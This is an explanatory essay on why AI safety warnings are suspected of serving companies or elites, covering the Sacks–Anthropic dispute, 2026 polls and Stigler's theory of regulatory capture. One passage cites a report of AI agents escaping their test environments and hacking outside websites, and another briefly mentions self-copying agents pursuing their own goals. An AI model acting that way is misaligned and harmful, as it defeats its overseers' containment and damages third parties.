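# Why AI safety warnings are suspected of serving the powerful, and what could answer the suspicion

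## What are AI companies and safety advocates accused of?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. It includes technical research, such as testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and policy work, such as drafting rules on what a developer must check before release. The field is publicly known largely for its concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Israel Hayom (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, sorted the fears into two kinds. In one, AI agents that can copy and upgrade themselves pursue their own goals and wipe out humanity along the way. In the other, a malicious person uses a powerful system to engineer something like a virus that could kill everyone. People who hold these fears also worry about smaller catastrophes,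 such as a cyberattack that knocks out power grids or financial networks.

Many of the best-known warnings come from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Their leaders have said publicly that the technology might end in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave researchers' odds of this as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Other warnings come from academics, nonprofit researchers and campaigners. Companies rarely talk this way about their own products, and many people have concluded that the warnings serve whoever gives them. These critics disagree about how, and they make at least four different accusations, which people tend to confuse in public argument.

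### Four separate accusations

The hype claim is that companies call AI dangerous to make it look powerful and valuable. As 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted, many of the AI industry's most vocal critics take this view. The reasoning is that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and an investor who believes in the danger will probably also believe in the revenue. If the claim is right, warnings should cluster around fundraising and product launches, and the people who give them should be calmer in private than in public.

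According to the distraction claim, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now, because attention and money are limited. A Senate hearing or a research budget devoted to extinction risk cannot also go to biased hiring software, surveillance or the use of AI in war. Unlike the hype claim, the distraction claim doesn't require anyone to be lying. It implies a trade-off that could in principle be measured, in which present harms get less news coverage and less of lawmakers' time as extinction gets more. One would also expect companies to welcome discussion of remote dangers while resisting rules on near ones. Researchers who study discrimination and labour conditions in the AI industry make this charge most often, and some former company staff have joined them.

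AI companies are accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The accusers, mainly venture capitalists and defenders of open-source AI, say companies warn of danger to obtain rules that keep out rivals. A licence application or a safety audit costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so an established firm can afford an expense that would bankrupt a newcomer. Developers who give their models away may have no revenue to pay for it. If the accusation is true, companies should be asking for licences and approvals, opposing exemptions for small firms, and fighting any rule that binds only themselves.

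The elite network claim is that a small group of wealthy donors and like-minded experts uses AI risk to gain political influence. The donors supposedly fund institutes, fellowships and campaign groups, which produce experts who then advise governments in line with the donors' existing beliefs. Accusers usually have in mind effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many members rank AI among the gravest threats. If the accusers are right, the organisations that warn about AI should share funders and staff, and warnings should increase where grants are given. The claim has backers in the Trump administration and among left-wing academics.

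### The arguments of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee to regulate his industry (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself out into the wild, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Senator Peter Welch likened the scheme to the licensing of nuclear reactors, Altman called it a great analogy. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, said she did not think a new agency was needed. IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI to rules on the technology itself.

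Supporters and sceptics of regulation both raised the suspicion of capture at the same hearing. Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's methods, named regulatory capture. He described rules that only look like action, under which "we just keep out the little players". Marcus still supported an agency. Senator Josh Hawley was more sceptical. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead.

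Altman had answered the charge just before Marcus made it. He told Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and not on startups or open-source projects that could not bear it. He had earlier told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to draw the line was a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. He preferred a cut-off based on what a model can do, which he thought more accurate but harder to write. He also said that a compute threshold would have to move over time, either up or down. Supporters can cite this testimony as evidence that OpenAI volunteered to bear the burden of regulation itself. Critics can reply that if the threshold is later lowered, it might cover the small firms that it now exempts.

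Some of the testimony suggested that Altman was sincere. He told the committee that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus, who was sitting next to him, said Altman's fear was "very apparent physically." That is one person's impression, but Marcus was also the witness who had raised the danger of capture.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics focused on the chief executives who signed, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies current systems, also signed, as did a long list of other academics, many with no product to sell.

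Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z backs AI startups, replied within days in an essay that described the alarm as a moral panic. According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, he divided the people behind it into "Baptists", who spread the panic as missionaries, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it. The labels come from American Prohibition, when preachers who hated drink and smugglers who sold it both gained from the ban. Andreessen counted the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. He wrote that anyone paid a salary or grant to promote fear of AI is probably one too, so his essay contains both the capture claim and an early form of the elite network claim. He wanted "open markets rather than regulation" to shape the technology, in the words of a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

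Andrew Ng made the capture claim more bluntly that October. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), had taught machine learning to Altman at Stanford. In an Australian Financial Review interview quoted in LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction. He said lobbyists were using the fear as a weapon. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took Ng's side. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of corporate lobbying and predicted that a handful of companies would control AI if they succeeded. Meta was giving away its own models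 at the time and stood to lose from any restriction on open release. Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which does not fit the claim that big technology companies invented it.

The left-wing version of the charge is just as old. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent research institute after Google forced her out, replied with three co-authors that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. The distraction claim originated in this dispute. Gebru made a broader accusation in a 2024 paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged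 to the circles they criticize. They argued that the people who want to build superhuman AI and the people who fear it are part of the same elite and share a family of ideologies, which includes effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics.

Andreessen and Gebru would agree that chief executives who warn of extinction shouldn't be trusted, but they want opposite policies. Investors and open-source advocates fear that the warnings will lead to regulation. Gebru and Torres want governments to intervene much more, but fear that the warnings will lead to the wrong regulation, or to none that addresses what the companies are doing now. Even if many people share the suspicion, we can't infer much about which policy they would support.

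### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The capture claim came close to being an official position in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", made it against Anthropic. He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had given a talk at a conference in Berkeley and then published it on his blog. Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that people could tame it only by first acknowledging it as real. He advised AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the same day. He also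 held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

The background to the remark was a California law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would have preferred one federal standard, and had backed the state law only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help the whole industry.

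Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks responded that the company's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states. In a long statement, Amodei complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions, listed the ways it worked with the government, and said it had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm that wanted rules to crush startups would have had no reason to hold out for the exemption, but this doesn't settle the matter, since a company may also gain from rules in other ways. 404 Media wrote that the capture argument would be more compelling if it did not come from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had found a more direct way to influence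 policy by working for the president.

Sacks soon added the elite network claim. By November 2025 he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) summarised as an alleged $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. In his October charge the beneficiary was a company that wanted to shut out competitors, while in this one it was a set of donors who wanted influence. Someone could hold both views by arguing that the donors and the company worked together, but evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

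In August 2026 Sacks repeated the capture claim on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he was prompted by the investor Gavin Baker, who said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote on X that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and that whether regulation entrenches the powerful "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and that the queues would give China an advantage. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thought Sacks was offering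 a false choice. He conceded that big restaurant chains find it easier than small ones to comply with food rules, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centres and making business harder for everyone in the industry. If so, the warnings are bad advertising, which weakens the claim that they are hype. Amodei denied that they were the main cause of the public's hostility and spoke of "a crisis of trust". He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

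### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in a series of posts that reached a huge audience. He had evidently expected the hype claim. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a passage that The Washington Times (2026) quoted, and he went on to say that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, the companies understate their fears in public, which is the opposite of what the hype claim implies. He is only one witness, though he had inside access. A commentator at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, found it suspicious that "this random guy" had appeared out of nowhere.

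Others backed him. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction seemed not unreasonable. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that an irreversible loss of control could come very soon. OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation, which a suspicious reader could hold against him. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the episode was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming election and with competition from open-source AI.

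Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and Altman seconded it. President Donald Trump responded on 14 September by posting that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump grouped these fears with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, in the middle of a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

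In one of the posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." He meant to criticize their business sense, but the question is also hard to reconcile with what Sacks had been saying for a year, that Anthropic wants rules because they would protect it from competitors. If Sacks is right, the rules would not bankrupt Anthropic, and its support for them is not puzzling. The capture claim becomes doubtful if they would bankrupt it. Trump's charge is closer to the elite network claim, with political opponents and a foreign rival in place of the donors.

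In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 27 September, Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain. She suggested that they had political goals ahead of the midterm elections, and that the leading labs and their investors stood to make money when the companies went public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight while no law did so. She also reported that the companies had used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders at a time when they needed fresh capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested that the warnings distract from harm AI already does. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said, while military AI systems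 "are already used to kill people".

In reply, a spokesperson for Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. That answers the argument from timing, because its position would predate the share offering. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn had reported in August that OpenAI paused some portions of its training for two weeks after a security incident, and that some of the largest runs were still on hold. A pause like that sets a company back, though how far is hard to judge from outside. Burke's case, which rests on timing and the opinions of informed people, shows that the companies had something to gain from their warnings, but not whether they would have kept quiet otherwise.

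### Why motive and accuracy need separate tests

A self-serving warning can still be true. Suppose a company acts in such bad faith that it would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds of danger by the ratio of the warning's probability if the models are dangerous to its probability if they are safe. That ratio is one, so the listener's estimate of the danger doesn't change. A listener who has established bad faith may therefore ignore the warning, but has not learned that the models are safe. The warning alone would be evidence of safety only if companies were more likely to issue it when their models were safe.

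People can judge motives by conduct, such as what a company lobbies for, what it gives up, who pays an advocate, and whether private statements match public ones. Judging whether a warning is accurate requires examining the AI systems themselves. Burke's own report describes AI agents that got out of their test environments and hacked outside websites. Those break-ins are evidence about the risk, whatever the companies hoped to gain by talking about them.

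The accusers have interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, Huang's company sells AI chips, and LeCun worked for a company that competed by giving models away. These interests don't make the capture claim false. Like the warnings, it has to be checked against the record of what the companies have asked for and opposed.

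## How many people share the suspicion?

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI worries them and whether they trust the companies that build it, but have seldom asked why people think the companies give warnings or propose rules. Two polls from 2026 did. In June, 43% of respondents said AI companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves, which is close to the capture claim. In September, 26% said AI leaders warn of human extinction as a form of marketing, which is close to the hype claim. There seem to be no comparable figures for the distraction claim or the elite network claim.

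### The two questions about motive

Verasight, an American survey firm, ran the June poll on its own account, surveying 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. The question about motives, printed in full in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), began with the premise that AI companies "have proposed regulations for the AI industry", and respondents picked one of four statements. The 43% chose the statement that the proposals mainly serve the companies themselves, by tilting the rules towards established firms to "block competition". Another 9% thought the companies were genuinely trying to prevent harm, 15% saw public interest and self-interest as equal motives, and 33% were unsure or felt they did not know enough. Among people who gave an opinion, almost two thirds took the suspicious view.

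That statement combines a motive, self-interest, with a method, blocking competition. Someone might instead think that companies act out of self-interest by proposing weak rules to head off strict ones. That person had to accept the phrase about blocking competition or pick an answer that fitted worse, so the 43% probably includes some looser suspicion. Verasight also didn't say which companies or proposals it meant. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, the model from Anthropic, whose proposals have caused much of the argument, so many respondents must have answered from a general opinion of the industry.

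Public First, a London polling company, carried out the Politico poll online from 13 to 15 September, questioning 2,064 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of them said that leaders who warn AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the leaders wanted to make AI products appear more powerful or important, which leaves roughly a quarter who gave neither answer. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) shortened the sceptical answer to "marketing stunt", which is a harsher charge, because many people wouldn't call it a stunt when a leader talks up a real fear to help sales.

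Public First began polling the day after Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Trump posted that the danger was a hoax while the poll was still running. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views by then, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's share offering. Respondents could therefore easily have heard the marketing explanation, and about a quarter of them accepted it.

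### Why the two figures differ

Verasight's June poll asked about proposed rules and Public First's September poll asked about warnings, so their results of 43% and 26% don't show that suspicion fell over the summer. An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still lobby for a law that suits his company. Someone who thinks this of Altman or Amodei would have been among the 43% in June and, in September, among the half who believed the leaders were sincere.

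The results also differ because the polls offered different answer options. Verasight let respondents give a mixed answer or decline to answer, and 48% did one or the other. A poll that pressed those people to choose might have found a suspicious majority, or many more who gave the companies some credit. Politico asked respondents to choose between sincere belief and marketing, but the two can go together. A respondent who thinks that leaders mean what they say and also enjoy the publicity has no obvious answer to pick.

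The news had also changed since June, when Anthropic was publicly disputing the safety of a new model with the US government and defending its own product. By mid-September, an insider had quit his job and accused frontier companies of gambling with people's lives. This change probably made the warnings easier to believe, though no one asked the same question before and after.

### Fear of AI together with distrust of its makers

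Many people may believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust what the companies want to do about it. The best evidence would be a survey table showing how each respondent answered questions about both views. Without one, the published totals still give a minimum for the overlap. If 85% of a sample hold one view and 43% hold another, the two figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of the sample must hold both.

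In Verasight's June poll, 85% were very or somewhat concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 43% called AI companies' proposals self-serving. Between 28% and 43% of American adults therefore held both views. At least 65% of the people who suspected the companies were also concerned about losing control of AI, so most of them did not treat their suspicion as a reason to dismiss the danger.

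However, the concern question made it easy to count as concerned, because two of its three possible answers ("very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned) expressed concern. If we count only the 46% who were very concerned, the totals no longer guarantee any overlap. Politico's figures don't guarantee one either, since the 63% of its respondents who saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity and the 26% who put the warnings down to marketing could be different people.

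Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, provides a stronger result. It gave respondents two answers on each side and found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% held both views. But the poll measured general distrust, and a person can distrust a chief executive for being reckless or incompetent without doubting his motives for issuing a warning.

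Support for outside rules is even broader. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, and people readily agree to safety when it seems to have none. At least a third of the sample must have said they were concerned about survival, distrusted the leaders and favoured the standards.

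People seem to support the companies' remedies even when they doubt the companies' motives. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety test results, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky release. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for measures much like the independent review and the blocking power, and Anthropic backed California's law on publishing safety protocols. At least nearly three quarters of the people who called company proposals self-serving must also have supported independent review. Some of this support may be weak, because Verasight gave no "don't know" option on these questions and people without a view had to pick a side.

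Other research has produced similar findings. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tested arguments for six government measures, including mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported the measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The argument for worrying was less successful. It relied on other people's warnings, and Engagious concluded that these didn't make the danger plausible. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), a survey with open-ended answers conducted in March and April, found that many respondents took Elon Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

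These studies do not separate reactions to a message from reactions to its messenger. To do that, a pollster has to give the same message to two random halves of a sample and change only the name attached. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes such an experiment on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the question mentioned only "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders. That difference is about as large as chance could produce in samples of this size, but among Republicans support was 59% without the name and 48% with it. Around the start of June, YouGov showed Americans five statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV and from AI leaders and critics, with the names removed. YouGov (2026) reported that majorities agreed with most of them, but nobody saw the statements with names, so the result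 doesn't show how much a chief executive's name would have lowered agreement with a warning. A pollster could easily test this by attributing the same warning to a company for some respondents, a university for others and no one for the rest.

### Whom people would put in charge

More Americans want the government to settle disputes over AI safety than want the companies to. In Verasight's poll, 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 15% said the companies should because they understand the technology better, and the rest were not sure. When asked about the current dispute over Anthropic's model, 30% trusted the US government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to say.

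More people support government oversight of AI in principle than approve of the current administration's handling of it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the reporters that the administration was letting the companies do whatever they wanted.

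"Independent" oversight may be popular partly because the term is vague. Neither Verasight nor Quinnipiac told respondents who would choose the independent evaluators, write the standards or pay for the work. One person could have pictured a federal agency and another a university laboratory or a private auditor working for the company it checks. The 89% and 86% who approved may well disagree about who should fund and run a real institution.

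### Age and party

In Verasight's poll, 53% of adults under 30 said the companies' proposals were mainly self-serving, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this gap arises because fewer of the younger adults were unsure (24%, compared with 38% of the older group). Among people with an opinion, the figures are 71% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance given the larger margins of error for subgroups.

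Fear of uncontrollable AI, by contrast, rises with age. Among adults under 30, 34% were very concerned about it, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. The two groups barely differ when the count includes people who were somewhat concerned, so younger adults share the concern but feel it less strongly. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans aged 18 to 29 had the sharpest drop in trust in businesses to use AI responsibly between 2025 and 2026.

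Party differences on motive are harder to establish. Verasight's published tables break down the question about motives by age but not by party. Press accounts of Politico's poll compare Harris and Trump voters on the size of the risk and on a pause, but not on whether the leaders are sincere. There is no direct evidence that Republicans are more suspicious, though it would be natural to expect so because Sacks and Trump have been among the loudest accusers.

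The closest evidence is mixed. Verasight found that 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge the company's model, while 9% trusted Anthropic more, a wider gap than among adults as a whole. Party loyalty may explain some of that gap, since the government was Trump's. When asked about disputes in general, with no company named, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans gave the government the final say. Large majorities in both parties supported independent review (91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans).

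Supporters of both parties tend to see AI as dangerous and differ mainly on how dangerous. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and Landymore noted that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The gap was wider on pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September.

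### Distrust of an industry and belief in a power grab

A person who dislikes AI companies may have no theory about their warnings. In Verasight's June poll, Americans judged whether eight kinds of company do more good or more harm. They rated AI companies a little better than oil companies and far better than social media or tobacco companies.

| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
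|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

People are more willing to say that the rich gain from AI than that the rich are plotting with it. A separate Verasight poll of 1,000 people, summarised in the firm's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), found that about 63% think AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations. The polling firm Blue Rose Research argues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) that voters connect AI with the cost of living and regard it as one more tool of "a system already rigged for the elite". That belief makes the capture claim easier to accept, but people who hold it may still think the warnings are honest, or may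 never have thought about them.

Fewer people agree as the accusation becomes more specific. About 74% distrust the leaders, 63% think AI mostly enriches the wealthy, 43% think the companies design their proposals to benefit themselves, and 26% think the warnings are marketing. These numbers come from different samples and months, so the exact gaps mean little. Distrust of the leaders is also much broader than a belief that they are grabbing power, so the 74% figure doesn't prove that the public holds that belief.

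### Britain and the rest of the world

British polls show a similar distrust of AI companies, although they too measure trust rather than views about motive. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. As in the United States, the companies are far from the bottom of the list, and YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* put tobacco and gambling firms well below them. Belief in the danger is about as common as in America. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

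Most British people also want someone other than the companies to be in charge. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, found 89% support for an independent regulator, according to mr-branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). But the *UK AI Compass* reports that 80% of people don't trust the government to manage AI and 85% want it to act more strongly, so at least 65% must hold both opinions. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, told its researchers, "It's for those people up there. It's not for us."

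Elsewhere people are much warmer towards AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), which tracks opinion of AI brands in many countries, found distrust almost entirely in the rich English-speaking world. In Africa, Asia and South America, trust exceeded distrust by around 50 points on average. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited Stanford data in which 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier. These figures don't measure suspicion of motives, since someone could like ChatGPT and still think its maker's warnings are a sales pitch. But they do suggest that people in these regions would be less receptive to the accusation than people in the US or Britain.

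### Trends and sponsors

Pollsters have asked each question about motives only once, so their results can't show whether the suspicion is spreading, but they have repeated some related questions. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The businesses include those that only use AI, such as banks and supermarkets. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, even though there had been far more talk of extinction in September.

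Polls that ask different questions can't be reliably compared. In August 2023, according to a collection of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Three years later, Quinnipiac's figure for distrust of AI leaders was 74%. The lower figure does not reliably show that distrust fell, because the first poll asked voters about self-regulation and the second asked all adults about trust. People can reasonably trust executives and still not want them to regulate themselves.

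Some sponsors also have a stake in the answers. The August 2023 poll was a joint project of YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI and regularly publishes polls on its regulation. The institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also reported that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Pollsters without such a stake have found similar support for rules, so there is little reason to think the institute got its majorities by slanting the questions.

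Sponsors probably have more influence over which questions get asked. Groups that want regulation pay for polls on whether people support it. They have little reason to pay for a poll on whether people distrust safety campaigners and their donors, which may be why there are no figures for the elite network claim. Opponents of regulation seem to have more reason to pay for that poll, but if they have, they haven't drawn much attention to the results.

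### Newspapers and social media

Nobody appears to have counted how often journalists or social media users accuse the companies of bad faith. The closest academic work is a study by researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, described in *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* (Robinson, 2026). The study found that AI companies use the tobacco and oil industries' techniques to influence policy, which bears on whether the capture claim is true rather than how many people believe it. Counting the accusations would require a sample of articles or posts about the warnings, and readers to record whether each one alleges a motive and, if so, which.

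Until someone does that, claims about what "everyone" says online rest on impressions. The 110 million views of Coxon's post include views from people who agreed with him, mocked him or scrolled past. Axios was describing a reaction among commentators when it wrote that many saw Hubinger's support for him as fear marketing. Politico's pollsters began polling within days of that reaction and found that about twice as many Americans thought the leaders meant their warnings as called the warnings marketing.

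## When do safety rules protect the firms they bind?

In Verasight's June poll, 43% of Americans thought AI companies proposed rules for their own benefit, although rules cost money and companies usually complain about them. Economists have worked out several ways a firm can gain from a rule, mostly by studying industries such as airlines, trucking and oil. Their reasoning also helps identify which kinds of safety rule a small firm has reason to fear.

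### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Only a government can lawfully coerce people, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power. It could obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or have the state fix prices. He thought most industries would rather keep out new competitors than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

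Stigler thought voters put up with this because learning about each policy takes more effort than it is worth to them. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but the cost per person was too small to decide many votes. The oil companies had far more at stake and could offer a political party money and support.

Stigler's conclusion went further than his evidence. A critic in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, wrote that he "overclaims". State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s did follow the interests involved. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways. But when Stigler tried to explain why some states licensed eleven occupations earlier than others, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. Large firms didn't always do best, either. The smallest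 oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, against 3.8% for the largest, which Stigler attributed to small firms' political strength.

Most of Stigler's examples concern prices and market entry. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, also considered rules meant to protect people. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks such a rule can do good on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, and many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 imposed expensive safeguards.

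Bruce Yandle explained how profit-seekers and moral campaigners come to support the same rule. As a government economist in the late 1970s, he reviewed proposed regulations and expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* compared these companies to bootleggers who, like Baptists, supported laws closing bars on Sundays. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer. Andreessen later borrowed the two labels, but Yandle's theory explains why a rule has supporters without settling whether the harm is real.

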